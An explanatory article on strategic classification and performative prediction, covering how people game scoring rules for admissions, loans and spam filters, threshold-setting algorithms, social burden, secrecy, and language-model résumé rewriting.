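# Strategic classification and performative prediction: scoring people who adapt to the score

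## How people respond when a rule scores them

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies people who change what a scoring rule can observe about them to get a better decision. Performative prediction is a wider field that covers every case in which using a predictive model changes the data or the outcomes that its makers wanted to predict. Both fields address a problem with standard machine learning, which assumes that future cases will resemble the training data. That assumption can fail when people know how a school, a bank or an employer will judge them, because they then have a reason to adapt.

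### The school that counts books

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use school admissions to illustrate the problem. A student's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so a school could use that number to pick out promising applicants. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the school counts them can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

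The example illustrates most of the field's terms. The number of books is a feature, an observable fact that the rule uses as input. The student's real promise is the target, the quality the school wants to detect. A classifier is a rule that turns features into a decision, here admission or rejection. The school, which designs and publishes the classifier, is the decision-maker. The parents are the agents because they respond to the rule, even though the school is scoring their child. What they spend on books is the manipulation cost, though this cost need not be money. Hardt and colleagues also discuss a spammer who deletes a link to malicious software to get past a filter. Deleting the link takes no effort, but it makes the message much less useful to the spammer, and that loss is the manipulation cost.

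Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the school admits every child whose home has at least 100 books. Hardt and colleagues score a rejection as −1 and an acceptance as +1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 units to the family. Let each book cost 0.025 units. A family with 50 books buys the 50 more it needs, because they cost 1.25 units, which is less than 2. A family with 10 books would have to spend 2.25 units, so it buys none. Each family has chosen its best response, the option that gives it the largest benefit after costs. In symbols, a family that starts at x moves to the value y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where f is the school's decision and c is the cost of the move.

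The break-even point is 20 books, so a rule written for homes with 100 books admits every child whose home started with more than 20. Every family that buys books stops at exactly 100, so the school cannot tell a home that began with 25 from one that began with 95.

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as the use of methods that break no rule but bring an unintended advantage. Later work makes a causal distinction between gaming, which changes the features but not the target, and improvement, which changes the features by changing the target. Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts a student who switches schools to get a better class rank with a student who studies more. The book purchase could be either. If the parents read the 50 new books with their child, and reading helps, the purchase is an improvement. The original correlation can't show which it is, since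 it would look the same whether books help children learn or are just more common in the homes of children who do well anyway. The basic model of strategic classification makes the pessimistic assumption that the features change and the target doesn't.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists described this kind of failure long before machine learning researchers encountered it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish this wording from the broader readings that came later. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the popular version, in which a measure that becomes a goal stops being a good measure. Goodhart's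 original claim is narrower and, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, concerns real patterns that depend on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. For example, the link between books and school success may be sound as long as no school counts books. Goodhart was not arguing against targets in general, and the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* observes that this would have been an odd position for a central bank economist.

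The economist Robert Lucas gave a reason for the collapse in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. Economists of the time used relationships estimated from past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that past data reflect the choices people made under the old policy, and that people choose differently under a new one. The standard illustration is the Phillips curve, a historical relation between inflation and unemployment that some economists mistook for a fixed trade-off governments could exploit. A more elaborate model of the same data does not solve the problem. Hardt and Recht stress in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that Lucas was criticising models that already accounted for change over time. Those models were weak because they relied on evidence that a new policy could invalidate.

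Neither warning lets a decision-maker calculate how bad the damage will be. Strategic classification makes this possible by adding assumptions about who moves first, what each side knows, and what a change costs. The break-even point of 20 books came from these assumptions. If books were ten times as expensive, the school's rule would admit only children whose homes started with more than 92 books, and the school might reasonably accept the gaming that remained.

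### The order of play

The formal model is a Stackelberg game, a game in which one side commits to a move first and the other responds to it. The idea comes from the economics of competing firms. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a leading firm that decides how much to produce, knowing that its rivals will then set their own quantities to maximise their own profit. The leader chooses with that reaction in mind. In the scoring case the published rule takes the place of the leader's quantity, and the changes of features take the place of the rivals' reaction. Podimata sets out the sequence in five steps:

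1. Chance determines the agent's original features.
2. The decision-maker, who has not seen those features, commits to a rule and announces it.
3. The agent learns the rule and compares it with their own features.
4. The agent chooses a best response, which may be to change nothing.
5. The decision-maker receives the features as they now stand and applies the announced rule to them.

As the decision-maker, the school solves the game backwards by working out how families would respond to each available rule, then picking the rule that gives the most accurate decisions after they respond. Hardt and colleagues define the decision-maker's payoff as the probability that the decision on the altered features matches the correct decision for the original ones. The agent's payoff is the value of the decision minus the manipulation cost.

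Hardt and colleagues analyse two versions of the problem, which differ in what the decision-maker knows. In the idealised version, the school knows the make-up of the population, the correct decision for everyone in it, and the cost of every change. In the more realistic version, it knows only the costs and a sample of past cases with their correct decisions. In both, the agent knows the published rule and the costs. Podimata considers the assumption that agents fully know the rule useful for studying the worst case but far from realistic, since people seldom know exactly how an institution decides. Another common simplification is to give every agent the same costs, which in the school example would mean that a poor family could buy 50 books as easily as a rich one.

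*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives a reason to model the decision-maker as moving first. If the designer of an email spam filter and a spammer choose at the same moment, the solution of the game protects the designer only if the spammer has no information about the filter, and a spammer can get such information by sending test messages. The paper therefore has the designer commit first and assumes that the spammer sees the filter. This assumption is pessimistic for a spam filter, whose owner does not publish it, but close to accurate for an admissions rule that the law may require a school to disclose.

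### Why an applicant is not an attacker

Machine learning has another large literature on altered inputs, which deals with adversarial attacks. An attacker makes a small change to an input, such as a photograph of a panda, so that the classifier labels it a gibbon. Researchers usually model this as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the classifier's designer loses. A school applicant, by contrast, wants to get in and gains nothing from the school's mistakes about anyone else.

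In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained to withstand an attacker who profits from any error, but its actual opponents have narrower goals. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. A classifier with ordinary training labelled 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, while one trained to withstand such an attacker labelled 79.8% correctly. The second classifier's accuracy fell to 45.5% against that attacker, but averaged 69.9% against opponents who each wanted just one particular wrong label per category. These percentages don't directly measure what would happen with loans or school places, but the cause of the loss does carry over. Training the classifier to block moves that its actual opponents had no reason to make lowered its accuracy.

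In admissions or lending, all agents want to be accepted, but this conflicts with the decision-maker's interest only when the agent is unqualified. A good student getting into a good college benefits both sides, so Hardt and colleagues found the earlier zero-sum models a poor fit. Podimata notes that qualified agents may still have to change their features if the rule would otherwise reject them. For example, a gifted child from a home with 30 books gets into the imaginary school only because the parents bought 70 more. Buying the books was gaming by the definition above, even though it corrected the school's error.

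Successful gaming can also hurt the person who does it. For example, a borrower who games a loan application may be approved and then default. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) models this by giving the agent a gain from every acceptance and a separate loss when the acceptance was a mistake. How much the interests of the agent and the decision-maker overlap therefore depends on what happens after the decision, which the basic model leaves out.

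### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalised strategic classification by leaving out the agent's reasoning. Its central device is the distribution map, a function that takes a model θ and returns D(θ), the joint distribution of features and outcomes that a population produces once θ is in use. The performative risk of θ is its average error on D(θ). Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

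The map covers features and outcomes, so either or both can change. In the school example, only the features change. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the outcome changes. If the bank's customers also adjust their payment patterns to look safer, both change. These changes can happen without deliberate manipulation. When a navigation service recommends the fastest road and enough drivers take it, the road fills up and the forecast fails. For this reason, Kehrenberg and colleagues reject the idea that performative prediction is only Goodhart's law renamed.

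Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. In this case, the distribution map takes each model to the population that results when people change their features to best respond to that model but keep their original outcomes. The decision-maker's best move in the Stackelberg game is then the performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest performative risk. It can differ from a performatively stable model, which would not change if retrained on the data it induces.

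The general framework does not require a cost function or a theory of what people want. Perdomo and colleagues instead assume a limit on how far the data can shift when the model changes a little. This avoids a known weakness of the strategic model, which predicts abrupt jumps in behavior when agents calculate perfectly. In the example above, a family with 21 books buys 79 more, while a family with 20 buys none. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) includes such jumps among the predictions of the rational-agent model that often do not match what people do.

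Generality also has drawbacks. A distribution map describes what changed but not why. A decision-maker who does not already know the map can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ and waiting. The basic map also ignores history, so a given model always produces the same data, whereas parents who have bought 50 books still own them after the school drops its rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the framework covers some problems that nobody should solve with its methods. They would rather keep an election forecast simple and open to audit than have forecasters model voters' reactions and build them in, even though the forecast can change how people vote.

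### Where the two fields came from

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a published forecast can still come true under some conditions. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) places performative prediction in the same tradition as this work and the Lucas critique.

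In machine learning, Brückner and Scheffer introduced the Stackelberg game in 2011, with spammers as the players who respond to the rule. Hardt and colleagues applied the game to people seeking admission or credit, in a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2016. They also required the rule to work for the whole population, including people outside the training sample. Perdomo and colleagues published a framework in 2020 that includes both earlier models.

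### The available defences

Researchers have developed most of their defences for targets that someone can eventually check, such as whether a borrower repaid. A person's wellbeing or moral quality is a harder case, because the truth is difficult to check and people disagree about the standard itself. A decision-maker who expects agents to respond can try the following:

- Anticipate the manipulation and set the rule to allow for it, for instance by demanding more books than the school would otherwise ask for. Hardt and colleagues supply an algorithm for choosing the threshold. The drawback is the social burden, the cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted under the hardened rule.
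- Keep the rule secret, make it partly random, or audit what agents report. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.
- Score features that agents can change only by changing the target, so that the best response is improvement.
- Retrain the model on the data that people produce in response to it, or commit in advance to rely less on data that they can easily change.
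- Where the prediction itself alters the outcome, estimate that effect and allow for it when choosing and judging the model.

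## Setting a rule that expects manipulation

A decision-maker can most easily set a rule that allows for manipulation when they know how difficult each change of features is for the people being scored. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do it in that case.

### Raising the cutoff

Suppose a decision-maker scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the qualified applicants are those whose original score is above 60. As in the school example, getting in is worth 2 units, so applicants will raise their score only if doing so costs less than 2. The model assumes they leave it unchanged if the cost is exactly 2. If each point costs 0.2, applicants will raise their score by just under 10 points at most.

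A published cutoff of 60 would therefore admit everyone who started above 50, so the decision-maker publishes 70 instead. An applicant who started at 59 would have to spend 2.2 to reach 70 and doesn't try, while one who started at 62 spends 1.6 and gets in. The cutoff of 70 admits exactly the applicants who started above 60, so every decision is correct.

Only qualified people pay for this result. Unqualified applicants spend nothing, because reaching 70 would cost each of them more than it is worth, and applicants who started at 70 or above already pass. Those who started between 60 and 70 are qualified, but they have to buy points to be accepted. If some of them don't, because they are honest or haven't heard about the rule, the decision-maker wrongly rejects them. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) object to spam filters of the same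 design because the best filter may reach its accuracy only if legitimate senders also rewrite their emails to get past it.

### Why one threshold is enough

Most applications contain many features, and the decision-maker could combine them in countless ways. Hardt and colleagues show that the search becomes simple when the manipulation cost is separable, which means that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

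Here x stands for the agent's original features and y for the altered ones. In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a cost to every possible set of features. The cost of changing from x to y is then the cost of y minus the cost of x. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. If y has a lower cost than x, the change is free.

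An agent facing such costs looks for the lowest-priced set of features that the rule accepts. Let s be that price. The agent gets in whenever s − c₁(x) is less than 2, that is, whenever c₁(x) is greater than s − 2. The rule affects who gets in only through s. The decision-maker can therefore replace any rule with one that accepts everyone whose features, after any manipulation, have a price of at least s, and has only s left to choose.

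If changing each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit, the rule weights the features by that effort. It ignores a feature people can change without effort, however well that feature predicted the target in the old data. It also gives the same decision to any two people whose original features would take the same total effort to reach, even if only one of them is qualified. The best accuracy any rule can reach once people respond, which Hardt and colleagues call the strategic maximum, may therefore be well below 100%.

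To find the threshold, the algorithm uses a sample of past cases with their correct decisions. For each past applicant it takes the highest cutoff that this person could have reached. It then counts how many people in the sample each of these cutoffs would misjudge after everyone had responded, and picks the cutoff with the fewest mistakes. Rejecting everyone is also an option. Suppose the sample has five people, who scored 50, 58, 61, 66 and 75, and that the last three were qualified:

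| Published cutoff | Admits people who started at | Mistakes in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 or more | 2 |
| 68 | 58 or more | 1 |
| 71 | 61 or more | 0 |
| 76 | 66 or more | 1 |
| 85 | 75 or more | 2 |
| none (reject everyone) | – | 3 |

The proof ignores moves that cost exactly 2, so the table counts the applicant at 61 as able to reach 71. The algorithm publishes 71, which is one point too high because the sample has nobody between 58 and 61 to show where in that gap the true cutoff lies.

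A larger sample closes such gaps. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule comes within ε of the strategic maximum if the number of past cases m satisfies

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

This formula requires about 400,000 cases to come within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. That is a worst-case guarantee, and an easy problem like the one in the table needs far fewer. The guarantee holds for any target, even one too complicated for ordinary learning algorithms, because the agents' movements blur the fine detail that would make the target hard to learn.

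### Costs that depend on the route

Some costs are not separable. A family that moves house to get into a school's catchment area would pay to move in either direction, whereas a separable cost would make one of the two moves free. The algorithm extends to costs that are the minimum of several separable ones, as when an agent can choose the cheapest of k methods, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

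For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the decision-maker knows the correct decision for every member of the population. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a population in which each move costs either 1.5, which makes it worth making, or 2.5, which is too much. Finding a near-optimal rule for that population would solve the puzzle.

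The theorem concerns only rules whose shortfall from the optimum shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't exclude a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point of it. It also describes the worst case, and real costs may be much more orderly than those in the proof.

### The spam test

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people review places. Half of the posts were spam. They used the 15 of the 60 available features that best separated spam from the rest, and rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1.

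The researchers set the costs by judgement. Removing a web address, phone number or email address makes spam less useful to the spammer, so they set that cost at 1 unit per standard deviation. Gaining followers also costs 1 unit, while adding words or capital letters costs only 0.1. They call these values rather arbitrary, so they gave the simulated spammers a different cost function, with slightly different weights and an extra term that grew with the square of the distance moved. They also varied how far the spammers were willing to go.

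The new algorithm was more accurate than a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes and ignores gaming. This held even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were noticeably wrong. A hybrid did better still over a wide range of conditions. It treated the standard classifier's score as one more feature that is costly to change, and so kept some of what that classifier had learned about spam.

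This test used real posts, but it simulated the spammers' responses with a formula that assumed they respond perfectly to whatever costs they face. The results show that the method tolerates errors in the cost function, but not whether real spammers behave like the formula.

### Social burden

The rule with a cutoff of 70 was perfect for the decision-maker but expensive for some of the people it judged. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this expense as the social burden, the average over all qualified people of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted:

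B(f) = E[ min c(x, y) over all y that f accepts | the person is qualified ].

Their model sets the value of acceptance at 1, but the examples here keep it at 2. Suppose the original scores of qualified people are spread evenly between 60 and 100. The social burden is then zero with a cutoff of 60, about 0.06 with a cutoff of 65, and 0.25 with a cutoff of 70. Doubling the safety margin quadruples the burden because twice as many people have to raise their scores, and by twice as much on average.

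Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when it costs more to look more likely to be qualified and nothing to look less likely. Under that assumption, any rule that is more accurate after people respond than the naive rule, which ignores gaming, also imposes a higher social burden. They argue that the right cutoff will usually lie between the naive one and the most accurate one. In the example, a cutoff of 65 lets in unqualified people who started between 55 and 60, but no qualified person bears a cost of more than 1 unit.

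An aid organisation choosing whom to help after a disaster may find neither extreme acceptable. The people in need are the least able to prove that they qualify, yet every false claim uses up supplies. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising a cutoff gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a rule. They mention self-published romance authors who traded tips about Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups.

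The social burden counts money and effort as pure loss. That is right when people buy books they never read, but it overstates the loss when the spending actually improves the target.

### Groups with different costs

So far, raising a score by one point has been equally hard for everyone. Now suppose it is harder for a second group, at 0.4 per point, perhaps because its members have less money or less free time. They can raise their scores by just under 5 points. With a cutoff of 70, only those who started above 65 get in, and the decision-maker wrongly rejects all the qualified members who started between 60 and 65.

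Lowering the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. At 65, the decision-maker classifies the high-cost group perfectly but admits unqualified members of the low-cost group who started between 55 and 60. At 67, it makes both kinds of mistake, admitting unqualified low-cost people who started between 57 and 60 and rejecting qualified high-cost people who started between 60 and 62. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. However the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake, a sensible cutoff lies between the two that would be perfect for each group alone. All the false acceptances are then in the low-cost group and all the false rejections in the high-cost group. Separate cutoffs of 70 and 65 would remove every error, but the model doesn't allow them because a decision-maker can seldom apply different standards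 to different social groups.

If the two groups are the same size and their scores are evenly spread, every cutoff from 65 to 70 misclassifies the same number of people. These cutoffs are therefore equally accurate, and the choice among them only determines which group bears the errors.

Hu and colleagues found that subsidising the group with high costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the decision-maker minds false rejections more than false acceptances and so has published a cutoff of 65. It then pays half of the second group's costs, which lowers their price to 0.2 a point. Both groups can now climb just under 10 points, so the decision-maker raises the cutoff to 70 and no longer makes any mistakes. But a member of the second group who started at 62 used to pay 1.2 for 3 points and now pays 1.6 for 8. One who started at 66 used to pay nothing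 and now pays 0.8. Nobody in that group is newly admitted. In the first group, some people lose their places and others pay more to keep them.

Groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, along with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher cutoff therefore places a larger burden, on average, on creditworthy black applicants, even if each point is equally hard for everyone to gain. This difference in burden grew as the cutoff rose. The score difference comes from real data, but the size of the burden depends on an assumption about how hard each point is to gain, because the data don't record what it took anyone to raise a score.

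### When the costs are unknown

All of these rules depend on knowing what a change costs. Researchers can try to measure this, as they did in a field experiment in Kenya, but many decision-makers can only guess. If a point costs 0.25 rather than the assumed 0.2, people can raise their scores by only 8 points, and a cutoff of 70 shuts out qualified applicants who started between 60 and 62. If it costs 0.16, people can raise their scores by 12.5 points, and some unqualified applicants get in.

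A decision-maker who judges many cases can learn from experience. Dong and colleagues model this as a series of rounds. In each round, the decision-maker publishes a rule and an agent arrives. The decision-maker doesn't know the agent's original features or how hard they are to change, and sees only the features the agent presents and, afterwards, the correct decision. Only unqualified agents, such as spammers, change their features in response to the rule, and they weigh a higher score against the effort of changing. The algorithm makes small random changes to the rule and measures whether its losses rise or fall.

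The measure of success is Stackelberg regret, which is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight, allowing for agents' different responses to that rule. Suppose a school used a cutoff of 65 and many applicants stopped at exactly 65. Without this allowance, a cutoff of 70 would appear to reject them all, when some would have raised their scores to 70.

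Dong and colleagues prove that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If no agents respond strategically, their upper bound on total regret after n rounds grows like √n, so halving the bound on the average takes four times as many rounds. If a fixed share of agents respond, it grows like n^(3/4), and halving the bound on the average takes sixteen times as many. The method also requires the decision-maker to learn the correct classification of everyone, including the people it turned away. An email provider might manage that, but a bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

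Other standard learning methods can fail completely when agents respond. The halving algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, follows the majority in each round, and deletes the rules that turn out to be wrong. Each mistake normally removes at least half of the list. But suppose each of ten candidate rules accepts a different certificate, and a qualified applicant could obtain any one of the ten. Nine of the ten rules reject any given certificate, so the majority accepts none, and the applicant gets no certificate and is rejected. This rejection is a mistake, but any of the ten rules would have admitted the applicant if published alone, so the algorithm deletes nothing and can repeat the mistake forever.

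Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, prove that the worst-case number of mistakes for any method without randomness grows at least in proportion to the number of different changes an agent can make. They also give a corrected version of halving. Up to a constant factor, it makes no more mistakes than the number of possible changes multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

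### One chance to get it right

Repeated learning doesn't help a decision-maker who can't risk early mistakes. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, give financial regulation and vaccination during an epidemic as examples. They study rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff, and ask what happens if the decision-maker must commit to one such rule based on a wrong guess about costs.

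In the worst case, any error in the cost function can make a rule useless. For any two cost functions in the model that weight the features even slightly differently, there is a population for which each has a perfect rule, but any rule that is perfect under one is no better than a coin toss under the other. The proof constructs this population to exploit the particular error, so few real populations will be as bad.

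Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also analyse a milder case, in which the qualified and the unqualified form two equally large bell-shaped clouds. Let μ be the distance from the centre of each cloud to the midpoint between them, σ the spread of each cloud, and e the error in predicting how far agents will shift their total score, measured on the same scale as μ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of correct decisions is

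½[Φ((μ − e)/σ) + Φ((μ + e)/σ)].

If μ is twice σ, the rule is correct 97.7% of the time when the guess is right, 92.0% when it is off by one σ, and 75.0% when it is off by two σ.

Errors of that size are easy to make when the cost of changing a feature is low. A decision-maker who thinks each point costs 0.42 when it really costs 0.40 expects people to climb 4.8 points when they can climb 5. If the decision-maker thinks each point costs 0.04 when it really costs 0.02, the estimate is still off by 0.02, but the expected climb is 50 points when people can climb 100. Such errors add up when there are many features.

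Overestimating how far applicants will raise their scores can exclude qualified people. A decision-maker who guesses that each point costs only 0.1 will expect people to climb 20 points and publish a cutoff of 80. If the true cost is 0.2, this cutoff rejects every qualified person who started between 60 and 70. Some movement helps the decision-maker because it lets qualified people correct a mistaken rejection, but a rule that overestimates movement relies on corrections that don't happen.

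The proposed remedy is to list the plausible costs and choose the rule with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose a point costs between 0.16 and 0.25, so that people can climb between 8 and 12.5 points. If scores are evenly spread around 60, the best cutoff is 70.25, which keeps the effective standard within 2.25 points of 60. For rules with many features, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give algorithms that repeatedly find the most damaging plausible cost and adjust the rule to reduce that damage. The adjustment discourages large weights on features that might be easy to change. The worst-case guarantee holds only if the true cost is on the list, but a longer list generally makes the rule less accurate under the true cost.

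### Rules that become impossible to learn

Even when the decision-maker knows how far people can move, their movement can make a simple learning problem impossible. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a case where each person is described by a single number and everyone can move the same fixed distance.

Learning theorists measure the complexity of a collection of rules by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A large enough sample will reliably identify a nearly optimal rule from the collection if this number is finite, but no sample size guarantees that if it is infinite.

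Filmus and colleagues construct a collection of rules with VC dimension 1, the lowest value for any collection that poses a real learning problem. A small version has one rule for every subset of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the decimals of the points a rule accepts encode its subset. The rule for the subset {1, 3}, for example, accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101. No two rules accept the same point, so a single accepted example identifies the rule.

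Suppose everyone can now move by up to ⅓, and three people start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓. Under the rule for {1, 3}, the person at 1⅓ can reach 1.101 and the person at 3⅓ can reach 3.101, but the person at 2⅓ can't reach any point that the rule accepts. The rule for each of the other subsets also admits exactly the people in that subset. The rules can now sort these three people in all eight possible ways, so the outcomes for two of them can't be used to predict the outcome for the third. The same method works with any number of people, and the full construction makes the VC dimension infinite however short the distance people can move.

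No admissions office would use such rules. Filmus and colleagues also prove that the problem does not arise if the rules and the possible moves can be described with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. That covers weighted sums of features, decision trees and the usual measures of distance. The negative result is consistent with the earlier guarantee for separable costs, because people on this line can move only a limited distance in either direction, whereas separable costs always make one direction free. It does show that simple rules combined with simple limits on movement can produce a problem that is not learnable.

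### When rewriting costs almost nothing

Raising the cutoff works because manipulation takes effort or money. Language models have removed most of the effort and expense of improving the wording of an application. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 57% of respondents admitted to using AI to create their résumé.

Cohen and colleagues took 50 résumés from people in the right occupation for an advertised job and 50 from people in other occupations, and asked eight language models to improve them without adding facts. They scored the results with open-source software that rates how well a résumé fits a job description. For a product manager's job, the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the unqualified résumés' scores until they were indistinguishable from those of the original qualified résumés.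 Weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not significantly raise scores on average. Some résumés scored lower after rewriting, and a second round of rewriting changed little.

These results suggested a model in which a résumé has two kinds of features. When a language model rewrites the résumé, it preserves fundamental features, such as years of experience, but replaces style features, such as vocabulary and layout, with its own style, which varies somewhat between attempts. An employer would do best to ignore style, as the theory of separable costs recommends for anything that is free to change. But most employers buy their scoring software and can't remove style from the score.

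Suppose such an employer wants to admit no unqualified applicants. The cutoff must be high enough to stop unqualified people who use the best language model, so it will also stop some qualified people who use a worse one. Hu and colleagues described the same unfairness, but in their case the advantage was a lower price per point rather than access to a better model.

Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer run every submitted résumé through its own language model and consider the rewritten version alongside the submitted one. This two-ticket scheme gives each applicant a second chance to have a résumé whose style scores well. It helps most when the applicant used a weak model or none. An applicant who already used a strong one gains little, since repeated rewriting has little effect. Unqualified applicants get a second chance too, but the researchers prove that under their assumptions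 the scheme still improves both accuracy and fairness. It also improved both in a test on real résumés. As the employer adds more rewritten versions, the decision depends less on which model the applicant used.

One assumption is that applicants don't let the language model invent qualifications, because an employer who finds out may blacklist them. The researchers told their models not to add facts, checked some of the outputs, and found no inventions. If the employer also uses a language model to score résumés, applicants who happened to pick the right model may have an advantage, since such models tend to favour text that resembles their own. Rewriting every résumé with the same model would probably reduce that advantage. It wouldn't help against an applicant who falsely claims ten years of experience, because the rewritten résumé would repeat the claim.

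## Secret rules, random rules and audits

A published cutoff lets applicants work out exactly what a higher score will get them. A decision-maker can make that benefit uncertain by hiding the rule, deciding partly at random, or checking some of what applicants report. Of the three, only checking directly addresses false reports, such as a claim to ten years of experience the applicant doesn't have.

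### Guessing a hidden rule

People still respond to a hidden rule, which they try to work out from the decisions they can see. American lenders use secret credit-scoring formulas, yet the internet is full of advice on raising a credit score. In Germany, a project called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that sets a cutoff designed to withstand gaming but keeps it secret. The firm assumes that people will guess the rule well enough to respond almost as if they knew it. The paper defines the price of opacity as the firm's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus what its error rate would be if it published the rule.

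Small errors in the guess can have large effects. Suppose the earlier decision-maker sets a cutoff of 70 to admit everyone who started above 60, but applicants think the cutoff is 68. Those who started between 58 and 68 climb to 68 and stop. Those who started between 68 and 70 stay where they are because they believe they are safe. The decision-maker rejects both groups. If starting scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, the guess is wrong about only the 2% of scores between 68 and 70, but it leads to the rejection of the 10% of people who started between 60 and 70, all of them qualified. The same qualified people would be rejected if applicants guessed 69.9.

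Guessing too high is less harmful. If applicants think the cutoff is 72, only those who started between 60 and 62 give up, but everyone who started between 62 and 72 raises their score more than they need to.

Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people who get a different decision because applicants guessed the rule wrong. They prove that the open rule would accept all of these people and the hidden rule rejects them. Secrecy can therefore reduce the firm's errors only when the people it excludes happen to be unqualified. Suppose the firm had carelessly chosen a cutoff of 62, which would admit everyone who started above 52 if it were public. If the cutoff is hidden and applicants guess 61, the firm rejects everyone who started between 52 and 62. This corrects the firm's decision for 8% of the population and makes it wrong for another 2%, so the price of opacity is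 negative.

Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule makes. Every rejection in the enlargement set that doesn't correct a mistake creates a new one, so if the set is more than twice as large as the open rule's error rate, the price of opacity must be positive.

The researchers also measured how much secrecy increased errors, using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They treated the site's risk scores as the correct decisions and simulated borrowers who each inferred the rule from a sample of past cases. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when borrowers had seen few cases, and still added about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With small samples, roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers were rejected but would have been approved under the open rule.

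Prosper's records also show who was connected to whom, so the researchers could let each simulated borrower learn from people up to two steps away in the network. One borrower would have been approved without changing any features. But the site had refused nearly all of this borrower's contacts, so the borrower guessed the rule wrongly and made a change that led to rejection. Another, with few contacts, wrongly concluded that the changes needed for approval weren't worth making. The borrowers' responses are simulated, but the unequal access to information comes from a real network.

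A firm that knew exactly how people guess its secret rule could account for their guesses and recover the usual guarantees. A firm seldom knows this, so keeping the rule secret also makes people's behaviour harder for it to predict.

Changing a hidden rule over time can lead the decision-maker to make more mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In hard cases, this can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people give to older rules. When γ is 0.9, that means ten times as many mistakes.

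*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies the partial release of information about the rule, an option between full secrecy and full disclosure. Results in this area depend heavily on what researchers assume people know, and Podimata notes that no model of partial knowledge has become standard. Disclosure also has a downside, which the field experiment in Kenya measured.

### Deciding partly by lottery

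A decision-maker can also publish the whole rule but leave some decisions to chance, so that a higher score raises the probability of acceptance without guaranteeing it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that such a rule can leave people with no reason to manipulate their scores.

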